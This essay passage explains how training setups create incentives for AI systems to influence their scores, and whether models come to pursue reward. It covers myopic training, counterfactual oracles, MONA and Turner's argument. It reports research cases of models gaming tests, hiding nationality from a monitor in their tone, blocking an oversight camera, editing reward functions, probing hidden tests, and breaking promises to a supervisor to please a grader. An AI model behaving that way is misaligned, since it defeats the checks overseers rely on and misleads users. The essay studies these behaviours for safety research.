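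The myopic model did much worse than the ordinary one on a task designed to require preparation. The target was sometimes a sum of ten awkward functions of earlier inputs, too much to compute all at once. When the sum was the target 30% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

On real text, preparation mattered far less. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could use only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from seeing earlier text. In a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size, which suggests that larger models do more pre-caching.

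Later work doesn't settle how far ahead large models prepare. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) finds that, in Gemma 2, features with an immediate use contribute more to predicting tokens several places ahead than pre-cached features do. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that models trained on a grammar task prepare mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also carry information about distant ones. In either case, the preparation improves the model's prediction of text it can't alter.

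When a trained model generates text, its tokens become part of its next inputs, but ordinary use doesn't update the model. In on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, the model's own tokens determine its later inputs during training. It then matters whether each token gets credit only for its own score or also for the scores of later tokens.

### Training on text and reactions the model has influenced

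The text is fixed only within one round of training, because people publish what models write and developers train later models on it. Developers may also train on users' reactions. The two-reply program shows how these arrangements differ.

Suppose users normally approve reply B 60% of the time and the worse reply A 50% of the time. But A flatters them, and the day after seeing it, they approve either kind of reply 80% of the time.

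- If each reply earns only its own approval, then for any given user B is at least as good as A, so training favours B.
- If a reply's return includes the next day's approval, A earns 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and B earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so training favours A.
- If the developer runs several versions for a month and keeps the one with the highest approval, a version that always flatters will reach 80% and win against one that always gives B.

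Suppose half the users have been talking to a version that always gives A and the other half to one that always gives B, and the pooled records show that people approve A 80% of the time and B 60% of the time. Training a new model on these records will also teach it to flatter, even if every reply is graded on its own. This is the same correlation as in the Q-learning experiment, where the program's past behaviour affects the average score of its present behaviour.

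Most of the theory concerns whether repeated retraining converges. A survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a result showing that, when models learn from earlier models' output, retraining converges if the model-generated share of the new training data is small enough. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a stronger result for cases where the model's influence is large. If even a small part of the target is beyond the model's influence, such as the real quality of a product, suitably regularised retraining converges in the direction of that part.

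This is reassuring about drift, since it means influence doesn't have to drown out the truth. But Hardt's proof assumes idealised retraining, in which each round only fits the latest data. It wouldn't cover a developer who rewards a model for next month's approval or keeps whichever version users like most.

Most experiments have studied cases where the signal does reward influence. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites several from 2024 in which language models learned to mislead users or tamper with their reward, including one by Marcus Williams and colleagues on training with user feedback. It also reports new experiments on agents that could affect how later steps of the same task were evaluated.

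### Drawing the path from action to score

A *causal influence diagram* makes it easier to see where such incentives come from. Tom Everitt and colleagues set out the method in *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (2021). Each box or circle represents a decision, a score, or some other fact about the world, and an arrow means that one directly affects another.

For the shop, one arrow runs from the forecast to the shop's survival, and another from survival to the score. A third runs directly from the forecast to the score, because the score compares the forecast with the shop's survival. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it could get a better score by controlling that thing. This is possible only if arrows lead from the agent's decision through that thing to the score. The path from forecast to survival to score makes an incentive to influence the shop's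 survival possible, and the earlier arithmetic shows that it exists.

Such a diagram shows which incentives may be present but, as Krueger and colleagues point out, not whether a learning method reveals them. It can also be incomplete. A diagram of the myopic prisoner's dilemma program would connect each choice only to the immediate reward, which is higher for defecting, yet PBT can still select for cooperation. The diagram has to include the selection among learners to show this.

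The diagram also suggests two ways to fix the forecast. One is to remove the arrow from the forecast to the event by making sure nobody reads the forecasts used for scoring. The other is to stop later results from counting towards the score.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed the first remedy for an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. They worried that a highly capable oracle might choose answers that manipulate its users, for instance into giving it more control. In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random device occasionally hides the answer, and an automated system later scores the hidden answer against what happened. The rest of the time, people read the answer, and the oracle gets zero reward whatever happens.

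Only answers that nobody sees can therefore earn a reward, so manipulating readers can't increase it. With a proper scoring rule, the best answer is the true expectation *given that nobody reads the answer*.

They tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. An unpublished forecast had no effect, while a published one changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unpublished forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would earn 6 without a forecast gets a forecast of 6 and then earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Retraining on published forecasts would instead settle on a forecast of 10.5, which would be correct because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

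The drawback of removing the incentive is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody had the forecast. Sometimes this is more useful. If we ask about future dangers, we want to hear what will go wrong if nobody takes precautions, so that we can take them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a variant in which the forecast is hidden only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning.

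The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if 1% of answers are hidden, it takes a hundred questions on average to get one scored example, and nobody can use that answer. The questions must also have answers that an automated system can check securely. To check an answer about whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody would have to test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. And when the first oracle's answer is hidden, users must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on what people do after reading the second's.

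### Limiting how far credit reaches

Farquhar and colleagues cut the path in the other place. *MONA* stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of its full return, each action gets credit only for

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate, before seeing any results, of how much the action will help later on. It is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0 and adding the overseer's foresight to the reward.

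In the earlier example of the vague question, an overseer might rate answering at once at 0.2 and asking for clarification at 0.81, so the program learns to ask. Once the user has clarified, the overseer might rate answering at 0.9 and asking again at 0.81, so the program answers. It can't gain by asking endless questions, as it could if these ratings were ordinary rewards, because MONA never adds up approvals from different steps.

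MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes several actions that together earn a high score in a way the designer wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive over later situations or later rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has one over all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval of its current action.

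They compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards at each step and changing only how far credit travelled.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It got a reward for correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step when the code passed, so the model learned to write trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

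In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in its tone. For an applicant with the same finances, it described a small surplus neutrally if she was Welsh and as a cause for concern if she was English. It scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and the monitor almost never detected this. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

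The monitor seems to have made little difference. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so it *rewarded* mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still used the hidden code. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third was a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was meant to end the task after one box. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, but the fully myopic agent didn't. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

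These results are strong evidence that how far back credit extends matters, because nothing else about the training signal changed. They are less informative about large-scale use, because the language-model tasks had only two steps and, in the programming task, the researchers prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

MONA's success depended on where the approval came from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The hidden code came back even though training was still myopic, because encoding information in the rewritten application led the frozen model to better decisions. Basing approval on observed results had restored the incentive that MONA was supposed to remove. An overseer must therefore judge whether a step *looks* useful, which limits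 the agent to plans that the overseer can understand.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent trained with it can miss good actions that people don't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. They therefore don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think it is enough to monitor and correct bad behaviour. They see it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

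MONA also doesn't help with hacks that take one step. A model can write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs, or tell a user what they want to hear. Making each step smaller leaves less room for this because more hacks would then need several steps, but it helps only if the overseer can judge the smaller steps reliably. A developer who trains several MONA agents and keeps the one with the highest total reward would again be selecting for long-term results, much as PBT did.

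Richard Ngo raised a deeper objection to myopic training in 2020, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A model may learn to pursue long-term plans during a task even if no update rewarded it for their results. Myopic training removes one reason for such behaviour to develop, but a model could still hack its reward over several steps because of a "character" it acquired in some other way.

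## Being trained by a signal and pursuing it

An aim is a property of the trained system, unlike the incentives in the previous section, which are properties of a training setup. We can see an aim only when scoring well and doing the task require different behavior.

Three far more capable versions of the two-reply program could all give reply B every time, but for different reasons. One might give B because it is the better answer, another because B is longer, and the third because it has worked out that the grader approves B. All three would earn a reward of 1 every time, so the reward couldn't favour any of them. But if the grader started approving A, the third would switch as soon as it found out, while the other two would keep giving B until further training changed them.

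### Turner's argument

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made the best-known case for distinguishing being trained by a reward signal from pursuing it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. The agent doesn't need to represent reward explicitly to meet this definition.

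Many people expected capable systems trained by reinforcement learning to pursue reward, partly because textbooks define the field as learning to maximise a numerical reward. Turner replies that this definition describes what the method does to the policy, not what the policy aims at. In an update like REINFORCE, the reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. This doesn't settle whether the policy will ever act for the sake of the reward, which depends on what it has learned from training.

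His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that point are about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the updates mostly strengthen those computations. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, but its training has not made it more likely to act in order to be updated. If it has learned to seek tidy rooms, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

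The argument depends on what the policy tries during training. If the robot hits the button by accident early on, the update makes hitting it more likely, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. Turner also points out that some theorems guarantee a learner will find the highest-reward policy only under conditions that fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

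He also claims that a reward is not a statement of how good an outcome is. A trainer might reward the robot for turning towards the bin because this is a useful first step, without thinking that facing the bin has any value in itself.

Turner later added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free method adjusts behaviour directly from rewards, without using a model of the environment to predict the results of each action.

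### Selection for reward is selection for whatever comes with it

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training that selects for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Turner makes this point in reply to the objection that training selects policies for high reward and so should produce ones that seek it.

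*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a game-playing agent received reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right rather than pursue either the coin or the reward.

Evolution is Turner's main counterexample to the inference from "selected for X" to "aims at X". Natural selection favours variants that leave more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. This refutes the inference, but it doesn't show how often selection for a score produces a system that pursues it. The analogy is also imperfect because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas a language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

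The same example also shows that a training method without an aim can produce a system that has one. The writer Gwern, one of Turner's critics, points out that evolution neither plans nor models the world, yet it produced people who do both, for instance when they want to win at Go.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) puts this more generally. Some people predict that powerful AI systems will pursue reward for its own sake, others that they will have a mixture of context-specific habits, and others that they will have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The justification for all three predictions is that a system with such motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different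 results in use. It also notes that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them.

### What "wanting low loss" could mean

Turner has separately distinguished four things that people mean by a "loss function", and the distinctions apply equally to reward:

- The *physical* loss is a computation on actual hardware. When the two-reply program has the label B and p = 0.2, the computer stores 1.61 somewhere in its memory.
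- The *mathematical* loss is the function −ln p. We can prove theorems about it, and no faulty memory chip can change it.
- A loss that *represents a goal* is one that people describe as capturing, say, good novel-writing. Turner would drop this usage, because it doesn't specify what we should expect to find in the code or in the trained system.
- A system that *cares about low loss* has the loss as part of its own aims.

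Even the last of these is ambiguous. One system might try to keep the number in memory low, and would overwrite 1.61 with 0 if it could. Another might try to predict the labels accurately, trading off errors as cross-entropy does, and overwriting the number would not help it do that.

The researcher Leo Gao makes a related point about systems that are part of the world they act on. Policies that get high reward can aim at different facts about the world. One policy could do the task so that the reward function reports a high value. Others could replace the reward function with one that gives higher values, change the stored reward value, or make a particular transistor misfire. A policy could also get high reward only as a means of keeping training from changing it.

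So "it cares about reward" doesn't specify what the system is pursuing. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser leaves this open too, because "reward without the task" could mean a grader's approval, a number in memory or something else, and a system might pursue one of these and ignore the others.

### Policies that plan, and policies that learn to learn

Gwern's main objection is that some systems do optimise reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a neural network to estimate its chances in a position and searches through possible continuations before it moves. He argues that with enough search, the actual results at the ends of games would override any errors in the estimates. Programs of this kind were known for giving up pieces or territory when ahead if this made winning more certain, because they were rewarded for winning, regardless of the margin.

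Turner replied that the program's play depends mostly on the network's estimates, which might reflect things that used to go with winning, such as capturing pieces. Gwern's argument seems stronger if "reward" means the mathematical function, since more search brings the program closer to maximising it. AlphaZero pursues winning, but it can't consider tampering with the reward number in its memory, because it searches only over legal moves and none of them changes that number.

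His other example falls within the scope Turner set. Suppose REINFORCE trains a version of the two-reply program that has a memory and receives its earlier rewards as inputs. Each episode has 20 questions, and a coin toss at the start determines whether the graders approve only A or only B. A program that ignores its past rewards averages 10 approvals. One that repeats an approved reply and switches after a disapproved one averages 19.5, because it has an even chance of being wrong on the first question and is right on all the others. Training on total reward therefore favours the second program.

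After training, with its parameters fixed, this program still follows the graders. If they change their minds halfway through an episode, it switches after one disapproval, whereas a program without the memory would carry on as before. The reward is an input as well as a multiplier, and a model-free method has produced a policy that uses it to choose actions. The program might still not be a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because nothing in its training distinguished approval from a correct answer. But limiting the argument to model-free methods doesn't rule out policies that seek reward.

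Other critics say the limit makes the argument irrelevant to the systems that matter most. They expect capable agents to be *model-based*, predicting the results of their actions and choosing accordingly, as people do for important decisions. That seems likely, but being model-based doesn't determine what an agent plans for. A model-based robot could plan for high predicted reward or for tidy rooms, and only in the first case would it be pursuing reward. People plan too, yet some sacrifice themselves for others, and many say they would refuse a machine that offered a lifetime of simulated pleasure. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training approaches anything like it.

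Another reply is that the researchers, rather than the policy, pursue reward. They compare algorithms by how much reward the resulting policies earn and keep the best. This is selection among learners, as in population-based training, but it too selects for everything that accompanies high reward on the tasks the researchers use.

### Gaming the task or going after the signal

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and many people took this as evidence against Turner. He responded in December 2025 that "reward hacking" had covered two different things since a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues:

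- In **specification gaming**, a system scores well through an unintended solution to the task, such as hard-coding the answers to the tests.
- In **reward optimisation**, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. It might overwrite the reward function, or search for whatever input its particular reward model scores highest.

His 2022 argument was about the second, and he considers nearly all observed cases to be examples of the first. In a review published with *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi agrees that it isn't true by definition that systems will optimise reward, but he counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as a real example of reward-seeking.

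Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model is pursuing the signal it was trained on, because a model may hard-code an answer out of habit or because it expects a grader to accept it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak tendency for models to exploit tasks more often at higher reasoning effort, though the effect varied greatly between models. The models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but they could have been aware of that without writing it.

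A model writing "to get higher reward, I should do X" does not settle whether it is pursuing reward. Turner lists several explanations: the model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for itself.

Turner withdrew his argument that a system would know nothing about reward early in training and so would form other aims first, much as people come to love their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. A language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, so thoughts about reward can occur from the first update, and the updates can strengthen them. He also now thinks developers could easily and deliberately make a model prioritise reward, and that a model might come to imitate the stereotype of a clever AI that always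 wants more reward.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously, and he has specified what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show all of the following:

- Given a clear choice, the system picks more reward without the task over the task without more reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or from examples of doing so.
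- The system tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

A system could fail this demanding test and still be troublesome. For example, a model that always does whatever its grader approves of, but never tampers with anything, wouldn't meet the third condition.

In the closest published test of tampering, from 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained versions of Claude on tasks meant to lead them gradually from mild gaming to editing their own reward function. The models made that edit in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, which Turner counts as support for his view. The result is evidence that those models didn't readily tamper, but it gives little evidence about whether they acted for the sake of approval in other ways.

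A system can also pursue a score outside training. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. If the developers don't use an evaluation score to update the model or to choose between models, the score reinforces nothing, and any interest the model has in it must come from earlier training or from the prompt.

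### Changing what a model believes about its grader

OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or supervised as some capabilities-focused reinforcement learning progressed. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a sceptical reading of the published transcripts, includes the researchers' statement that successful reward hacking stayed very rare while this reasoning increased.

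To test whether such thoughts drive behaviour, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is broader than Turner's reward optimisation, because it includes pleasing the grader as a means to something else and doesn't require tampering.

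Simply telling a model what the grader likes doesn't work well, because models can recognise the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader had a particular preference. These documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

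Their first attempts failed because of an inference the model made. They had built a model that tried to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read documents saying that European law required a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns that the grader likes a style might similarly infer that users like it.

The solution was to set two authorities against each other. In one version of the documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the users prefer single ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers train one copy of the model on each version and compute

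share of double quotes when the grader wants them − share when the users want them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers did the same for two other coding-style questions, and used OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law as further authorities.

They applied this to four stages of o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late stages, whichever authority it was compared with. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to what it read about any authority.

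A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted tasks finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
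|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, and it also grew in a second test, where the model could finish its task only by falsifying reports. The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing tasks didn't teach it to break promises. Nearly all of the gap arose because its behaviour improved once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This also suggests that the late model already behaved as if finishing the task mattered most.

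These numbers don't meet Turner's test, even though 87% is above 70%. Breaking the promise both completed the task and satisfied the grader, and the model didn't touch the reward signal. One transcript shows a choice closer to the one in Turner's test. The user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked that example for its clarity. Across their tests of this kind, two of the o3 models took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts.

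Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader on one matter of style rose from 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have produced something more general than test editing, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

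A plausible reason is that training reinforces a habit more often when it helps with more kinds of task. Suppose training covers 1,000 kinds of task, with ten rewarded attempts at each. A habit that helps with only one kind gets ten updates, while a habit of working out what the grader checks could get 10,000. Turner raised this possibility in 2022, but noted that training on many tasks selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. A habit of doing what the user asked would get the same 10,000 updates if every grade were accurate. But where careless graders approve cheating, only the habit of working out what they check keeps earning reward.

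The measurements have serious limits. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. On the agentic coding tasks, the growth was smaller and uncertain. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning many times before the method worked, so a result of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret. Fine-tuning could also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. Differences in how convincing the documents were might bias the gap measured at any one stage, but they can't easily explain why the gap grew, because every stage used the same documents.

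Some supporting evidence comes from inside the models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily hacked environments differently from others. Anthropic also found that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so that representation helped the model earn reward. Neither method can determine whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or used it to get something else.

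### Predictors and imitators

When a model is trained only to predict fixed text, influencing the world does not lower its loss, but the model might still learn to pursue a score by training on examples of that behavior.

Højmark and colleagues built such a model to check their method. They put gpt-oss-120b in a simulated workspace whose documents described the conflicting wishes of users, leadership and a grader, and told it to act for the grader. They kept the runs in which it obeyed, removed the instruction, and had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing the grader were its own goal. They then trained a fresh copy on these edited runs with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On short Python problems, the new model favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The same procedure with different examples produced a model that favoured leadership and, less reliably, one that favoured users.

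This isn't a pure case of imitation, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, and the model already tended to favour the grader before this fine-tuning. The researchers also suspect that so little fine-tuning taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences. But all three models were trained with the same loss, so the examples, not the kind of loss, determined whom they tried to please.

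The grader-pleasing model also wasn't pursuing its own training signal. It was trained with cross-entropy on the example runs, but it pursued the approval of the grader described in the documents. Internet text describes people chasing exam marks, profits and points in games, and a capable enough predictor can learn to imitate their pursuit of these goals. Gwern notes that this depends on the data as well as the model's size. A predictor trained on random strings of words would have no goals to imitate.

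On fixed text, a system that cares about its loss and one that simply predicts would behave identically and get the same updates, because the way to get a low loss is to predict the text. A predictor might therefore pursue low loss itself, but the training loss is no reason to expect that. The difference would appear only later, for instance if the system could choose what to write and made the text repetitive so that its next predictions would be easy.

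A return-conditioned model can use a score without pursuing it. Given the input "score 1", the two-reply program gives B because B was paired with that score in its records. If its developers announced that graders now preferred A, the program would still give B, because it cannot process the announcement. The grader-pleasing model also learned from a supervised loss, but it changed its code when it learned something new about the grader.
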